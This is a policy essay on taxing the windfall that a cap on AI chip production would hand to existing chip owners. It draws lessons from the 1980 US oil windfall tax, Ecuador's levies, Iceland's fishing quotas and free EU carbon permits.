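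The hardest case is a chip bought after negotiations begin but before the cap takes effect. The prospect of a windfall would strongly encourage such purchases. Under the approach Congress took in 1980, that would be a reason to tax them at a low rate, because Congress wanted more oil. A government that caps chip production wants fewer chips, so it should tax these late purchases at least as heavily as earlier ones.

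Congress limited the 1980 oil tax to 90 percent of the net income from each barrel, and the same limit would work well in a tax on chips. A production cap keeps some chips in service that owners would otherwise have scrapped, but a badly designed tax could lead owners to scrap them anyway. Suppose an old chip rents for $1.00 an hour under the cap, costs $0.60 an hour to run and would have rented for $0.50 without the cap. Taxing the full $0.50 difference in rent would leave the owner with $0.50, which doesn't cover the running costs, so the owner would switch the chip off. The 90 percent limit would reduce the tax to $0.36 an hour, leaving a profit of $0.04 an hour and a reason to keep the chip running.

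### Forecasts, lost production and repeal

Congress's staff forecast that the oil tax would raise $393 billion between 1980 and 1990, but it raised $80 billion. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, which cost the Treasury about $37 billion in income tax. After that and some smaller adjustments, the government was left with $38 billion, or 17 percent of the net revenue the staff had forecast.

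Oil prices fell when forecasters had expected them to keep climbing, while inflation pushed the base prices up and American production declined. The tax raised $15 million in fiscal year 1987, compared with a forecast of $52.5 billion. The forecast was more at fault than the tax, which was supposed to stop collecting money when the windfall disappeared. Chip rents could fall just as suddenly, as they did in November 2026, so a government would be unwise to commit the revenue from a clawback in advance.

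The tax probably reduced US oil production. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the country lost between 1.2 and 4.8 percent of its output from 1980 to 1986. It calculated this by multiplying the fall in producers' after-tax price by an assumed response, and the range reflects disagreement about how strongly producers respond. The low end assumes that a 10 percent lower price reduces output by 2 percent, and the high end assumes 8 percent. Production was probably still higher than it would have been under the old price controls.

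The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Windfall Profit Tax*, written while the tax was in force, argued that the tax deterred investment and that repeal would slow the decline in production. The department was part of the Reagan administration, which had favoured repeal since the 1980 election campaign. The argument is still plausible for new wells, because even at its lowest rate the tax took more than a fifth of the amount by which the price exceeded the base.

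Congress taxed only domestic oil, so American producers could not pass the tax on to refiners, who could have bought imported oil instead. The tax reduced domestic output, and imports rose to replace it. A country that taxed chip windfalls on its own would have a similar but worse problem, because owners can move chips abroad, unlike oil fields. Customers can also rent computing power from another country. Governments that agreed on a cap would therefore do well to agree on a minimum clawback too, or to restrict the movement of existing chips.

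The tiers also made the tax complicated. About a million people and organisations had a taxable interest in American oil, sometimes hundreds of them in a single property. Applying the tax meant assigning each barrel to a tier, and lawyers could argue over what counted as one property. Congress's auditors called it "perhaps the largest and most complex tax ever levied on a U.S. industry". Sorting chips by date of purchase would be easier, because owners usually have invoices that show the date.

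Congress repealed the tax in August 1988. By then it raised almost no revenue, but companies still had to file the paperwork. Lawmakers also worried about growing dependence on foreign oil and about the oil industry's loss of roughly a third of its jobs since 1982. Opponents of repeal pointed out that the government had already paid most of the cost of setting up the system, and that the system would be useful if prices rose again.

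### A gamble in which the state taxes only the winners

The economic case for letting owners keep their gains is that taxing gains while ignoring losses can make a fair risk not worth taking. Suppose an investor has an even chance of winning or losing $100, and so breaks even on average. If the state takes half of any winnings and ignores losses, the investor either wins $50 or loses $100, for an average loss of $25. No sensible person would take that bet to make money, even though the tax falls only on winners, who can easily afford it.

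The 1980 tax was flawed because it took a share of the gain when oil sold above a base price but paid companies nothing when it sold below. In 1988 the average world oil price was $13.25 a barrel, below the base price of $19.54 for most old oil. If the Treasury had covered 70 percent of that shortfall, the same rate it charged major companies on gains, it would have owed them about $4.40 a barrel.

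Governments could also ban the use of some existing chips, which would leave their buyers with worthless chips. Suppose a firm buying a chip sees a 10 percent chance of a cap within three years, which would make the chip worth $36,000, and a 10 percent chance of a ban. Otherwise the chip will be worth $15,000 at the end of the three years. The table compares what the firm can expect if the state leaves it alone, takes the whole windfall, or takes the windfall and also pays the firm $15,000 after a ban.

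| Outcome | Chance | No clawback | Full clawback | Full clawback and relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production cap | 10% | $36,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Ban on use | 10% | $0 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Neither | 80% | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| **Expected value** | | **$15,600** | **$13,500** | **$15,000** |

Without a clawback, the expected value is

0.1 × $36,000 + 0.1 × $0 + 0.8 × $15,000 = $15,600

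Together, the possible cap and the possible ban raise the chip's expected value $600 above what it would be if governments were certain to do neither. A full clawback removes the chance of a gain but leaves the chance of a loss, so the expected value falls by $2,100 to $13,500. That drop is 7 percent of the $30,000 the firm pays for the chip, enough to put off some buyers.

The firm's complaint has some merit. After a full clawback, it can expect $1,500 less than if governments had promised never to cap or ban anything. On these numbers, a state that offered no relief could take about 29 percent of the windfall before the firm became worse off on average than with that promise. That share would be smaller if a ban were more likely, and if the chance of a ban were 14 percent or more, any clawback would leave the firm worse off on average. Nobody knows these probabilities, so it is hard to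 derive a tax rate from this argument.

### Whether owners took the risk that paid off

The argument assumes that buyers thought about a cap, and probably few did. Ornn's prices for long contracts in August 2026 implied that H100s and H200s would lose value quickly, whereas traders who thought a cap was likely would have had reason to pay more. This evidence is indirect, because fear of bans or a slump would push the same prices down. Buyers who did not consider a cap cannot say they were counting on the gain from one.

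Awkwardly, that answer would give buyers who never considered a cap a good claim to relief if a ban came. They probably never considered a ban either, so they received no discount for the risk of losing everything. The answer will also weaken once governments seriously discuss a cap and buyers take it into account.

Chip buyers who expect a cap should expect a clawback too. The 1975 law that extended oil price controls set them to expire on 1 October 1981, so a company that drilled in 1976 could expect to charge the market price after that date. But in 1974 President Ford had proposed a windfall tax to accompany decontrol, and in 1975 a Senate committee had approved another. A well-informed driller would have expected both the higher price and the tax. Chip buyers may likewise allow for some chance of a clawback, in which case they would pay less for the chips from the start.

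More importantly, chip owners took a commercial risk, betting that customers would want computing power and that better chips would not arrive too soon. When demand boomed in 2026, that bet earned them high rents, which they deserve as a reward for the risk and which a proper clawback would leave alone. A cap would add a gain that has nothing to do with how well they judged the market, so the risk they took gives them no special claim to it.

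An owner could respond that investors do not buy risks one at a time. A chip has a single price that covers everything that might happen to it, including events nobody has imagined, and nobody will reimburse the owner for the bad ones. This is a reasonable point about unforeseen losses, but it doesn't give owners a claim to every unforeseen gain. It supports treating losses and gains from the same source in the same way, so a state that takes the value its cap adds to chips should also compensate owners for the value its ban destroys.

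The distinction between commercial and political risk can be harsh on a firm when business is bad. Suppose demand slumps and the chip would be worth $5,000 without a cap, but the cap raises its value to $13,000. A full clawback takes $8,000 and leaves the firm with the $5,000 it would have had anyway. If the state let the firm keep the $8,000, as the firm might think fair, customers would be paying higher rents to cover a loss that the state had not caused.

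### Sharing losses as well as gains

*Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (Domar and Musgrave, 1944) analysed how a tax changes an investor's willingness to take risks. The effect depends a good deal on loss offset, which lets an investor subtract losses from other income before paying tax. With full offset, the state shares losses at the same rate as gains.

Musgrave gave an example in *Federal Tax Reform* (1945). An investor earns a salary of $10,000 and pays tax at 25 percent. He puts $2,000 into a venture and loses it all. His taxable income falls to $8,000 and his tax falls by $500, so he is only $1,500 poorer. The tax would also have taken a quarter of any profit. It reduces the possible gain and loss in the same proportion, so the venture offers the same reward for each dollar at risk as it would without the tax.

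A partial clawback of chip windfalls could work the same way. If the state takes half of what a cap adds and pays half of what a ban destroys, the possible gain on the chip falls from $21,000 to $10,500 and the possible loss from $15,000 to $7,500. The chip's expected value is then $15,300, because the firm keeps half of the $600 it would have gained on average from political risk. If the state takes and pays the full amounts, the chip is worth $15,000 whatever governments do.

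Domar and Musgrave expected that investors might respond to a tax with full offset by taking more risks, since the tax made each one smaller. If the tax halved a firm's exposure per chip, the firm could restore its original level of risk by buying twice as many chips. Some later scholars concluded that an income tax therefore places no real burden on risk-taking. Brooks (2013) argues in *Taxation, Risk, and Portfolio Choice* that investors would not fully restore their original risk, because the tax makes them poorer and more cautious, and larger bets would expose them to larger losses. He adds that Domar and Musgrave never claimed investors would do so. If Brooks is right, firms would not buy enough extra chips to offset the tax fully, which should reassure a government trying to limit computing power.

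Many firms would need relief in cash. Musgrave noted that a new company that fails has no other income to deduct its losses from, and suggested that the Treasury might pay it a refund. An AI startup that lost all its chips to a ban would be in that position. Large cloud companies could use a tax deduction instead, as long as it was worth as much as the share of the windfall that the state would have taken.

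The obvious difficulty with full relief after a ban is the cost, which would be about $300 billion if each of the world's 20 million or so frontier chips were worth $15,000. Governments could not pay for it with money from a clawback, because in this example the ban happens instead of the cap. Taxpayers would have to pay, and many would object to compensating companies whose machines had become too dangerous to use.

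Full relief would also encourage firms to ignore warnings. A company sure of receiving $15,000 after a ban has no reason to consider how likely the ban is, and may buy chips that will soon stand idle. Paying less than the full loss would keep firms somewhat cautious. A government could also refuse relief for chips bought after it had publicly proposed a ban, just as it could refuse to let late buyers profit from a proposed cap.

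On balance, the risk argument supports relief for owners who lose from a ban better than it supports letting owners keep their gains from a cap. If a government promises that relief, it can take most of the windfall without making chips a bad investment. If it won't, owners have a reasonable claim to keep a share, which should be larger if they had good reason to fear a ban when they bought the chips.

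### Buying chips before an expected cap

Investment before the cap would depend heavily on whether buyers expected a clawback. Suppose progress in negotiations raises the chance of a cap from 10 to 50 percent, while the chance of a ban stays at 10 percent. Without a clawback, a chip's expected value rises from $15,600 to $24,000, which gives firms a strong reason to stockpile. With a full clawback, it stays at $13,500, because the chip is worth $15,000 to the firm with or without a cap. A believable promise to take the windfall would therefore remove the profit from stockpiling, and the government should make it before the talks are far advanced.

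A clawback would not remove every motive for stockpiling. A developer that wants to train large models might stockpile chips because it fears being unable to get them later at any price. A clawback charged yearly would make those chips more expensive to keep, but the developer might gladly pay it. Only a limit on purchases, or a cap that took effect soon after its announcement, would deal with that kind of buying.

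Factories could not expand in time to meet a rush of early buying, so much of its effect would be to raise prices. Chipmakers would then collect a large part of the windfall before the cap began, leaving less for the state to take from chip owners. To take the whole gain, a government would also need to tax the extra profits chipmakers made during the negotiations.

A temporary tax on income could make chip stockpiling worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* warns that companies might respond to such a tax by making extra investments to reduce their taxable income, and an AI company would naturally invest in more chips. A charge on the chips themselves would avoid this problem, because buying more chips would increase the amount owed.

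A clawback without relief could also deter purchases that nobody wants to prevent. If the chance of a ban rose to 30 percent, the chip's expected value would fall to $10,500, and a hospital might put off buying a system for reading scans. Waiting may be sensible if the hospital's chips are likely to become unusable. But if governments only mean to restrict large training runs, they could avoid this harm without giving up much by promising early that small and medical users will keep their chips.

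### Ecuador's levies and foreign investors

Foreign investors may have treaty protection that domestic ones lack. After oil prices soared, Ecuador imposed a levy in 2006 that took 50 percent of oil companies' revenue above a reference price, then raised it to 99 percent in 2007. Perenco brought a claim under a treaty with France. Arbitrators at ICSID, the World Bank's investment centre, found in their *Decision on Remaining Issues of Jurisdiction and on Liability* (2014) that the 50 percent levy did not breach the treaty, and noted that Perenco was still making good profits and drilling new wells. They held that the 99 percent levy broke the treaty's promise of fair and equitable treatment. Ecuador argued that Perenco still earned roughly what it had expected when it signed its contracts, but the arbitrators thought this gave too little weight to the risk the company had taken. Burlington,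 Perenco's partner in the same oil fields, could not make the same claim because the American treaty dealt with taxes differently, as the law firm Skadden (2015) explains. Neither tribunal considered the levy an expropriation, but Ecuador later took over the fields, and both companies won damages. Burlington received $380 million, according to IISD's *Ecuador awarded USD41 million in counterclaim against U.S. oil and gas company* (2017), and Perenco was awarded $449 million, according to IAReporter's *Ecuador ordered to pay Perenco $449 million US*. Both had to pay Ecuador for environmental damage or neglected equipment. Perenco's contracts had promised it a share of the oil, including the benefit of higher prices. Most chip owners have no such promise from a state, and a clawback limited to the profits a cap adds would still leave them the profits of an ordinary boom, which Ecuador's 99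 percent levy did not.

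## Iceland's fishing quotas and the claims of those who relied on them

Unlike Perenco, which could point to a contract, most owners who object to a new levy can argue only that they relied on the old rules when they made their plans. Icelanders have debated such claims for decades. Their government gave away fishing rights in 1984, let the recipients sell them, and started charging for them only after many recipients had sold.

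### Free quotas and a later fee

By the early 1980s Icelandic boats were catching more cod than the stock could bear. The government limited the total catch and, from 1984, divided it among existing vessels according to what each had caught in the previous three years. Each vessel's right for the year was

catch right = vessel's share × total allowable catch

A boat with 0.1 percent of a 200,000-tonne limit could land 200 tonnes. Owners paid nothing for their shares, and the Fisheries Management Act of 1990 made the shares permanent and almost freely tradable. An owner who wanted to retire could now sell their shares for a large sum, and a newcomer had to buy or rent quota from an existing holder. By most estimates, the original recipients have since sold well over 80 percent of the quota, although company mergers make the exact figure uncertain.

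Parliament did not charge a fee on catches until 2004. Someone who received a quota share for free in 1984 and sold it in 2000 has never paid the fee, while the buyer has paid it on every catch since 2004.

The fee is now 33 percent of the estimated profit from catching each species. The latest amendment, Alþingi's *Lög um breytingu á lögum um veiðigjald, nr. 145/2018 (aflaverðmæti í reiknistofni)* (2025), defines most of the terms:

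fee = 33% × (catch value − running costs − depreciation − estimated interest)

Running costs include crew wages, fuel and fishing gear, and the law sets the estimated interest equal to the depreciation. Officials turn the result into a rate per kilo for the whole fleet, so a crew that fishes more cheaply than others keeps the saving. A regulator could similarly set a yearly charge for each model of chip, based on average rents and running costs. But the Icelandic fee uses results from two years earlier, and that delay would suit chips less well than fishing. A chip owner would pay in 2028 for the high rents of September 2026, perhaps during a slump.

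### The increase of 2025

Most Icelandic fish never reach an open market. The companies that own the boats usually own processing plants too, and sell the catch to themselves. If they set a low price, the profit on which they owe the fee shrinks. The 2025 law therefore values cod and haddock at Icelandic auction prices, and herring, blue whiting and mackerel at Norwegian ones, with a 20 percent reduction for mackerel. In this invented example, the change nearly quadruples the fee:

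| ISK per kilo | Company's own price | Auction price |
|---|---|---|
| Catch value | 320 | 400 |
| Running costs | 250 | 250 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated interest | 20 | 20 |
| Profit for the fee | 30 | 110 |
| Fee at 33% | 9.9 | 36.3 |

Officials could likewise charge AI developers that run their own chips as if they had rented the chips at the market rate.

Hanna Katrín Friðriksson, the industry minister, expected the change to raise up to ISK 10 billion a year on top of the 10.2 billion companies already paid. She had increased the exemptions after municipalities and small operators complained, according to Iceland Monitor's *Revised Fishing Fee Bill introduced in Parliament* (2025). The law forgives 65 percent of the first ISK 15 million a company owes on cod and haddock, and 45 percent of the next 55 million. A company that would otherwise owe ISK 70 million therefore pays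 35.5 million.

The opposition kept the debate going for 160 hours, the longest in the parliament's history, until the Speaker invoked a rule that limits speaking time (Quentin, 2025, *Fisheries Levy Bill debate curtailed*). The bill passed on 14 July 2025 by 34 votes to 23. Parliament softened it by reducing the fee on the five species to 85 percent of the full amount in 2026 and 95 percent in 2027. It also asked for a study of the effects on fishing towns by the end of 2027.

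WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country* reports very different claims about how much the state would take. The government said companies would keep 67 percent of their profit. Fisheries Iceland, the industry association, said the fee and other charges together would take more than 70 percent. Part of the gap may come from how each side measures profit. In the table, the new fee is 33 percent of the official profit but 73 percent of the profit that the company's fishing arm would record before interest, which is ISK 50 a kilo. The rest of the profit appears in the accounts of the company's processing plant.

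The early effects are unclear. In October 2026 Guðmundur Kristjánsson, the head of the fishing company Brim, said that fees had fallen since the previous year and complained that nobody dared to invest because the formula was so unpredictable (Gunnarsson 2026, *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári*). Kristjánsson is an interested party, and his remark is not an official figure, but the fee could fall because it depends on past profits and on how much the fleet catches. Bergþór Ólason, the parliamentary leader of the opposition Centre Party, had predicted that the minister would soon be in court over the law. No such lawsuit seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

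### What each owner relied on

A holder who bought chips before anyone expected a cap relied on a law that let manufacturers make as many as they liked. In the earlier example, that reliance protects the $15,000 each chip would be worth without the cap, but gives the holder no claim to the $21,000 the cap adds.

Iceland's boat owners had a better claim to their windfall in 1984 than chip owners would have under a production cap. They had bought boats to fish all year, but the catch limit forced them to leave those boats in harbour, and free quota partly made up for that loss. A cap on new chips would not stop anyone from using old ones. Chip owners would have a similar claim only if the agreement also restricted what they could do with their chips.

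Owners' claims change if a government promises, before the cap, that firms may keep any value the cap adds to their chips. Suppose this promise raises the price of new chips from $30,000 to $34,000, and three years later the government breaks it and takes $21,000 per chip. A $4,000 refund would put a buyer back where it would have been without the promise, but the government would have to refund the full $21,000 to give the buyer what it was promised. The harm from relying on the promise supports only the $4,000 refund. The case for the full refund depends on the separate idea that governments should keep their promises even when breaking them would do people little harm.

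The wording of the promise also matters, because grandfathering can mean only that owners may go on using their chips without a new licence. A government that promised no more than this could still tax the windfall. The moral case for grandfathering comes up again with Europe's carbon permits, and European law has a doctrine of legitimate expectations that covers official assurances.

A later purchaser has a much stronger claim than the original holder. Suppose the firm sells its chips for $36,000 each after the cap begins. That price includes the full value of the scarcity, so the buyer has no windfall. If the state then takes $21,000 per chip without warning, the buyer is left with a chip worth only $15,000 to it, and the seller keeps the gain.

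| When the state acts | Seller's windfall after the charge | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| It collects before the sale | $0 | $0 |
| It announces the charge before the sale and collects afterwards | $0 | $0 |
| It announces and collects after the sale | $21,000 | $21,000 |

In the middle row, the buyer allows for the charge and pays the seller only $15,000, just as buyers of CFCs could allow for tax rates published in advance. The outcome therefore depends on when buyers learn of the charge, and the safest time to tell them is when the cap becomes law. A charge announced late is worse than an ineffective one because it takes the money from someone who never had the gain.

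### How long a state can wait

Companies that bought their quota now hold most of Iceland's total, so a fee that took all the profit would ruin many buyers while sparing the people who sold to them. Charging a third of the profit is a compromise that lets buyers keep most of what they paid for, but it also lets any original recipients who never sold keep most of what they were given for free.

Buyers had some warning, because the 1990 Act declared the fish the common property of the nation and provided that allocating catch rights gave nobody ownership or irrevocable control of those rights. Many fishermen still borrowed heavily to buy quota. A general statement that the state might act probably has little effect on prices, because buyers cannot tell when it will act or how much it will take. To affect chip prices, a law would need to include a rate, or at least a formula, for what the state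 would take.

In 2009 a new Icelandic government planned to recall the quotas and reallocate them over 20 years. A slow recall is a sensible way to treat people who have paid for something permanent, since they have time to earn back much of the price. It would not work for chips. The firm's chips have three years left and the cap adds $7,000 a year to what each one earns. If the state took 5 percent of that in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 15 percent in the third, it would collect

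$350 + $700 + $1,050 = $2,100

That is a tenth of the windfall, and by then the chips would be worn out.

The short life of chips also limits the harm to later purchasers, because they pay for only a few years of scarcity. Some will still have paid a great deal, and a government that acts late could exempt them and charge the sellers instead. The exemption would have to be limited to unrelated buyers, because otherwise a firm could sell its chips to a sister company at $36,000 and present it as an innocent buyer. Even then, the government might not be able to collect from sellers that had spent the money or closed down.

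### Whether investors should expect the law to change

American legal scholars have argued since the 1960s about whom the state should protect when it changes a rule. Frank Michelman gave the best-known defence of settled expectations in a 1967 article on compensation for property. He compared three quantities: the net benefit of a measure, B; the cost of identifying and paying the losers, S; and what he called demoralisation costs, D. These are the distress of uncompensated losers and their sympathisers, plus the work and investment that people give up because they fear the same treatment. On his utilitarian test, the state should go ahead only if

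B > the smaller of S and D

and should compensate when S is smaller than D.

The test separates the groups of chip owners fairly well. Taking the windfall from an original holder should cause little demoralisation, because the holder keeps what it paid for. Taking $21,000 from someone who paid $36,000 last month would alarm people thinking of buying other things the state might tax. The buyer's invoice shows the price, so compensation would be cheap to arrange. The test's weakness is that demoralisation depends on how people happen to feel. Holders who have kept a windfall for years may be furious to lose it, and their anger would count in their favour even if they never had a good claim.

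Michael Graetz argued against protecting expectations in 1977. He noted that a tax law can apply only to future income and still lower the value of assets people have already bought. If Congress ended the tax exemption for interest on municipal bonds, the bonds would lose value that day, even though no past interest became taxable. A yearly charge on chips would lower their price in the same way. Graetz thought investors should anticipate legal changes as they do market changes. When losses would be very large, he preferred to phase in the new rule rather than exempt old investments from it.

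Louis Kaplow extended the argument in 1986, treating compensation for legal change as a kind of free government insurance. People with free insurance take too little care and build things that the next law will make useless. He also treated gains and losses alike, which is awkward for advocates of a clawback. If investors should bear their losses from new laws, they should normally keep their gains too, because expecting both leads them to prepare for coming laws.

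That reasoning works when it is useful for people to prepare. A firm that expects a ban on leaded petrol and builds a refinery for unleaded fuel helps everyone and deserves encouragement. Kaplow's case for leaving gains alone is weak when a firm stockpiles chips before a cap, because there is no such reason to encourage it. A chip's price reflects what its user will pay but not the danger that led governments to act, so it gives the wrong signal about how many to buy. Kaplow did not mean his 1986 article as a rule for every case. In *Transition Policy*, he says that others had often read it without its qualifications, and he lists taxing gains among the policies a government might consider.

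Graetz and Kaplow do weaken the later purchaser's complaint. Suppose buyers see a 25 percent chance that the state will take the windfall. They will then pay

$36,000 − 25% × $21,000 = $30,750

A buyer loses $15,750 if the state acts and gains $5,250 if it never does. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cancel out, so a buyer who got this discount made a fair bet and lost. But someone who bought after ministers had ruled out any charge would have received no discount, and the state could hardly blame that buyer for believing them.

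Debt makes such losses harder to bear. A buyer who borrowed $25,000 towards the price would owe $10,000 more than the chip was worth after the clawback, and the lender might go unpaid. In *Retroactivity Revisited*, Graetz rejected much of what his critic Avishai Shachar had written about him, but accepted that Shachar had extended Graetz's theory by taking liabilities into account.

Logue (1996) defends government promises in *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment*. A state that offers a tax break for an investment will be tempted to cancel the break once investors have spent their money. Investors know this, so they demand a better offer at the start. Doran, another tax scholar, summarises Logue as favouring a general commitment in advance to full relief when the rules change.

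Such a commitment can be worth having for chips. Suppose a government wants owners to move their chips to sites that inspectors can visit, which would cost the owners $2,000 per chip. In return, it promises to reduce any later windfall charge by $3,000 per chip. If owners think there is an even chance that the government will break its word, they value the reduction at $1,500 and refuse to move the chips. The government would have to offer more than $4,000 to persuade them. Breaking one promise to chip owners could create this kind of doubt and make a treaty more expensive to enforce.

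Ramseyer and Nakazato (1989), in *Tax Transitions and the Protection Racket*, also objected to the assumptions behind Graetz's and Kaplow's work. The racket in their title suggests the danger that a legislature free to impose new burdens on existing chips at any time could collect campaign money from owners every year in return for leaving them alone.

Logue's argument supports keeping promises a government made to change people's behavior, so it does not help a holder who bought chips before the cap and was promised nothing. Governments should therefore make few promises and keep them. They could guarantee holders the value their chips would have had without a cap, say from the start that they will tax any value above that, and avoid encouraging anyone to count on more.

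### Two fishermen without a quota

Reliance protects people already in a business. Those outside it have a different complaint, which two Icelandic fishermen took to the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson had fished since they were young. They owned a boat with a fishing permit but no quota of its own, and had to rent catch rights from others at prices they found exorbitant. In 2001 they told the fisheries ministry that they would fish without quota to get a court ruling. They landed a few tonnes of fish, mostly cod, and reported themselves. A court fined each of them ISK 1 million, with three months in prison if they did not pay, and Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2003.

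In *Haraldsson and Sveinsson v. Iceland* (2007), a majority of the committee found that Iceland had breached the Covenant's guarantee of equality before the law. The majority accepted that any quota system favours some people over others, and that recent catches might have been a reasonable basis for a temporary scheme. But Iceland had made that basis permanent, even though its own law described the fish stocks as common property. Owners who stopped fishing could sell or rent out their quota instead of returning it to the state for others to use. The committee asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review the system.

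Several members dissented, some because they thought the majority had paid too little attention to what the system did for fish stocks and the economy. Yuji Iwasawa argued that states should have more freedom when they regulate the economy than when they treat people differently because of race or sex. His criticism seems fair, since almost any licensing scheme gives some advantage to those who came first. The finding is easiest to defend on its narrowest ground, that a state should not turn public property into permanent private wealth based on three years' catches.

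Iceland refused to compensate the fishermen. In its reply, recorded in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up Jurisprudence* (2008), it warned that compensation could bring claims from everyone else in the same position. It added that it might also have to pay the quota holders if it took the quotas back, although it conceded that the holders did not legally own them. The fishermen answered that the number of other victims was no reason to deny them a remedy. They also argued that the constitution did not require payment to quota holders, and that putting all the quota up for sale would lower its price and reduce the economic shock.

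The committee's members disagreed about what they had asked for. Ivan Shearer, who was following up the case, recalled that the committee had demanded radical changes, but Michael O'Flaherty thought it had only requested a review. O'Flaherty also wondered whether symbolic compensation might sometimes be enough.

Iceland regards the committee's findings as non-binding, and in May 2008 its Supreme Court refused to reopen the fishermen's case, according to the Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *Civil Society Report on the Implementation of the ICCPR* (2012). That December, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from another Icelander, whom the state had punished for setting out to catch lumpfish without a permit. The court found neither discrimination nor a breach of property rights.

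Iceland did widen access to its fisheries slightly. The Government of Iceland's *Fifth periodic report of States parties* (2010) describes coastal fishing permits for people without quota, first issued in 2009, and a bill that would limit the catch under them to 6,000 tonnes a year. Parliament also authorised an extra 2,000 tonnes of lumpfish quota, which the state would sell for a fee. Critics objected that this would raise the catch about 80 percent above scientific advice. The committee closed the case in 2012, noting a "partly satisfactory implementation" (Government of Iceland 2012). The 20-year recall never happened. When the industry ministry proposed the higher fee in 2025, it stressed that the quota system itself would not change.

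### What a new AI developer could claim

A startup founded after a chip cap would be in much the same position as the two fishermen. It could legally enter the business, but only by buying or renting chips from firms that were there first. On the earlier figures, renting 1,000 chips would cost it $7 million a year more than without the cap.

Only individuals can complain to the committee, so the founders would have to show that the rule had harmed them personally. The United States has not accepted the complaints procedure, and China has not ratified the Covenant. The claim itself would be weaker too, because chips are not the common property of a nation under any law and the holders paid for theirs.

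New chips made under the cap offer a closer parallel. If a government reserved them for the companies that had bought the most in the past, it would be doing what Iceland did in 1984. A startup could fairly ask why purchases in, say, 2024 to 2026 should decide who may buy chips in 2035. The government might answer that a few large developers are easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones. That could justify keeping newcomers out of the largest training runs, but it would be a poor reason to deny chips to a company that wants to use them to read medical scans.

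The committee asked Iceland to compensate the fishermen and asked nothing of the quota holders. The same approach seems right for chips, because chip owners did not write the rule that excludes the startup. The startup's complaint is against the government, which could use the proceeds of a clawback to compensate it.

Cash might not help newcomers much, however. If the government gave every startup $7 million to rent chips, the startups would bid up rents for the same number of chips, and much of the money would go to the chip owners. A reserved share of computing time, like the coastal fishing permits, would be more useful. That share would have to come out of the existing supply, because extra chips would weaken the cap just as extra lumpfish quota weakened the catch limit.

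## Free carbon permits in Europe and the attempts to recover their value

In 2005 the European Union limited the total carbon dioxide emissions of power stations and heavy industry, and gave most of the permits free to companies that were already emitting. This was roughly what Iceland had done with cod. Power companies raised their prices despite the free permits, and several governments tried to recover the gain. The EU's highest court let Spain do so in 2013, but has since objected to Czech, Slovak and Hungarian taxes on companies that received free permits.

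### Why free permits raised prices

A permit in the EU Emissions Trading System allows a company to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Each year companies must hand in enough permits to cover their emissions, and they can buy more or sell any they don't need. The 2003 directive that created the system required governments to give away at least 95 percent of the permits for 2005–07 and 90 percent for 2008–12. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) reports that power companies received about 60 percent of the permits in the first period.

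A company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it, which economists call an opportunity cost. Suppose a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide sells for €20, and a coal-fired power station spends €30 on fuel and emits 0.85 tonnes for each megawatt-hour it produces. Each megawatt-hour uses up €17 worth of permits, so the company will want at least €47 for it. At any lower price, the company would do better to switch off the station and sell the permits.

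In a typical wholesale market, every power station receives the price asked by the most expensive one still needed to meet demand. The permits therefore raise the price for everyone:

price rise = pass-through rate × emissions of the price-setting station × permit price

The pass-through rate is the share of the permit cost that reaches the electricity price. It can be less than 100 percent if customers use less power, if cleaner stations replace dirtier ones, or if companies fear that the government will step in. If the coal station sets the price and the rate is 80 percent, the rise is

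80% × 0.85 × €20 = €13.60

| Per megawatt-hour | Value of permits used | Gain with free permits | Gain if it had to buy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal station | €17.00 | €13.60 | −€3.40 |
| Gas station | €9.60 | €13.60 | €4.00 |
| Nuclear station | €0 | €13.60 | €13.60 |

The nuclear station gains as much as the others, although it needs no permits and received none. Chip owners would be in much the same position under a production cap, since they would gain without receiving anything from the state.

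### How much companies gained

Sijm and colleagues estimated the pass-through rate in two ways. First, they took the 2005 price of electricity for delivery in 2006, subtracted the cost of fuel, and measured how closely the remainder followed the permit price. The rate was 60 percent for German off-peak power, 117 percent for German peak power and about 80 percent in the Netherlands. Second, they compared German prices for immediate delivery with prices at the same hour in 2004, before the system began, and concluded that companies had passed on the full cost. Overall, they estimated a rate of 60 to 100 percent.

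These estimates are rough. A rate of 117 percent probably includes some of the effect of rising gas prices, which also pushed up electricity prices. The Dutch peak rate was 78 percent for all of 2005 but only 38 percent for January to July. An official measuring a chip windfall in the first months of a cap could get a similarly misleading figure, because markets take time to adjust.

Sijm and colleagues estimated the Dutch power industry's windfall at €300 million to €600 million a year, assuming a permit price of €20. The consultancy Frontier Economics had estimated a windfall of only €19 million for the four largest companies in 2005. It assumed that they had sold 90 percent of that year's power in 2003 and 2004, when permit prices were low. That assumption may have been fair for the first year, but old contracts run out. A cloud company that had rented out its chips at fixed rates before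 a cap would also appear to have gained very little at first.

British power companies gained an estimated £800 million a year, even though they received permits for only 134 million of the 157 million tonnes they emitted. In the same model, permits for 45 million tonnes would have been enough for the industry as a whole to break even. The government could therefore have kept about two-thirds of the free permits without leaving the industry worse off, though some companies would have lost money.

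Governments gave industry free permits because they feared that steel or cement makers would lose business to foreign competitors or move abroad. *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* (de Bruyn, Juijn and Schep, 2021) estimates that fifteen industrial sectors in 19 countries gained between €30 billion and €50 billion from 2008 to 2019. Surplus permits accounted for about €1.6 billion, and using cheaper credits from climate projects abroad accounted for another €3 billion. The other €26 billion to €46 billion came from higher product prices.

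That last figure depends on pass-through rates taken mostly from earlier studies, such as 55 to 75 percent for iron and steel and 20 to 39 percent for cement. De Bruyn and colleagues multiplied each sector's rate by its emissions and the permit price, then subtracted the profit the sector had probably lost to imports. To estimate those losses, they had to use American data on how readily buyers switch to foreign goods. Carbon Market Watch, a group that campaigns on carbon pricing, commissioned the study.

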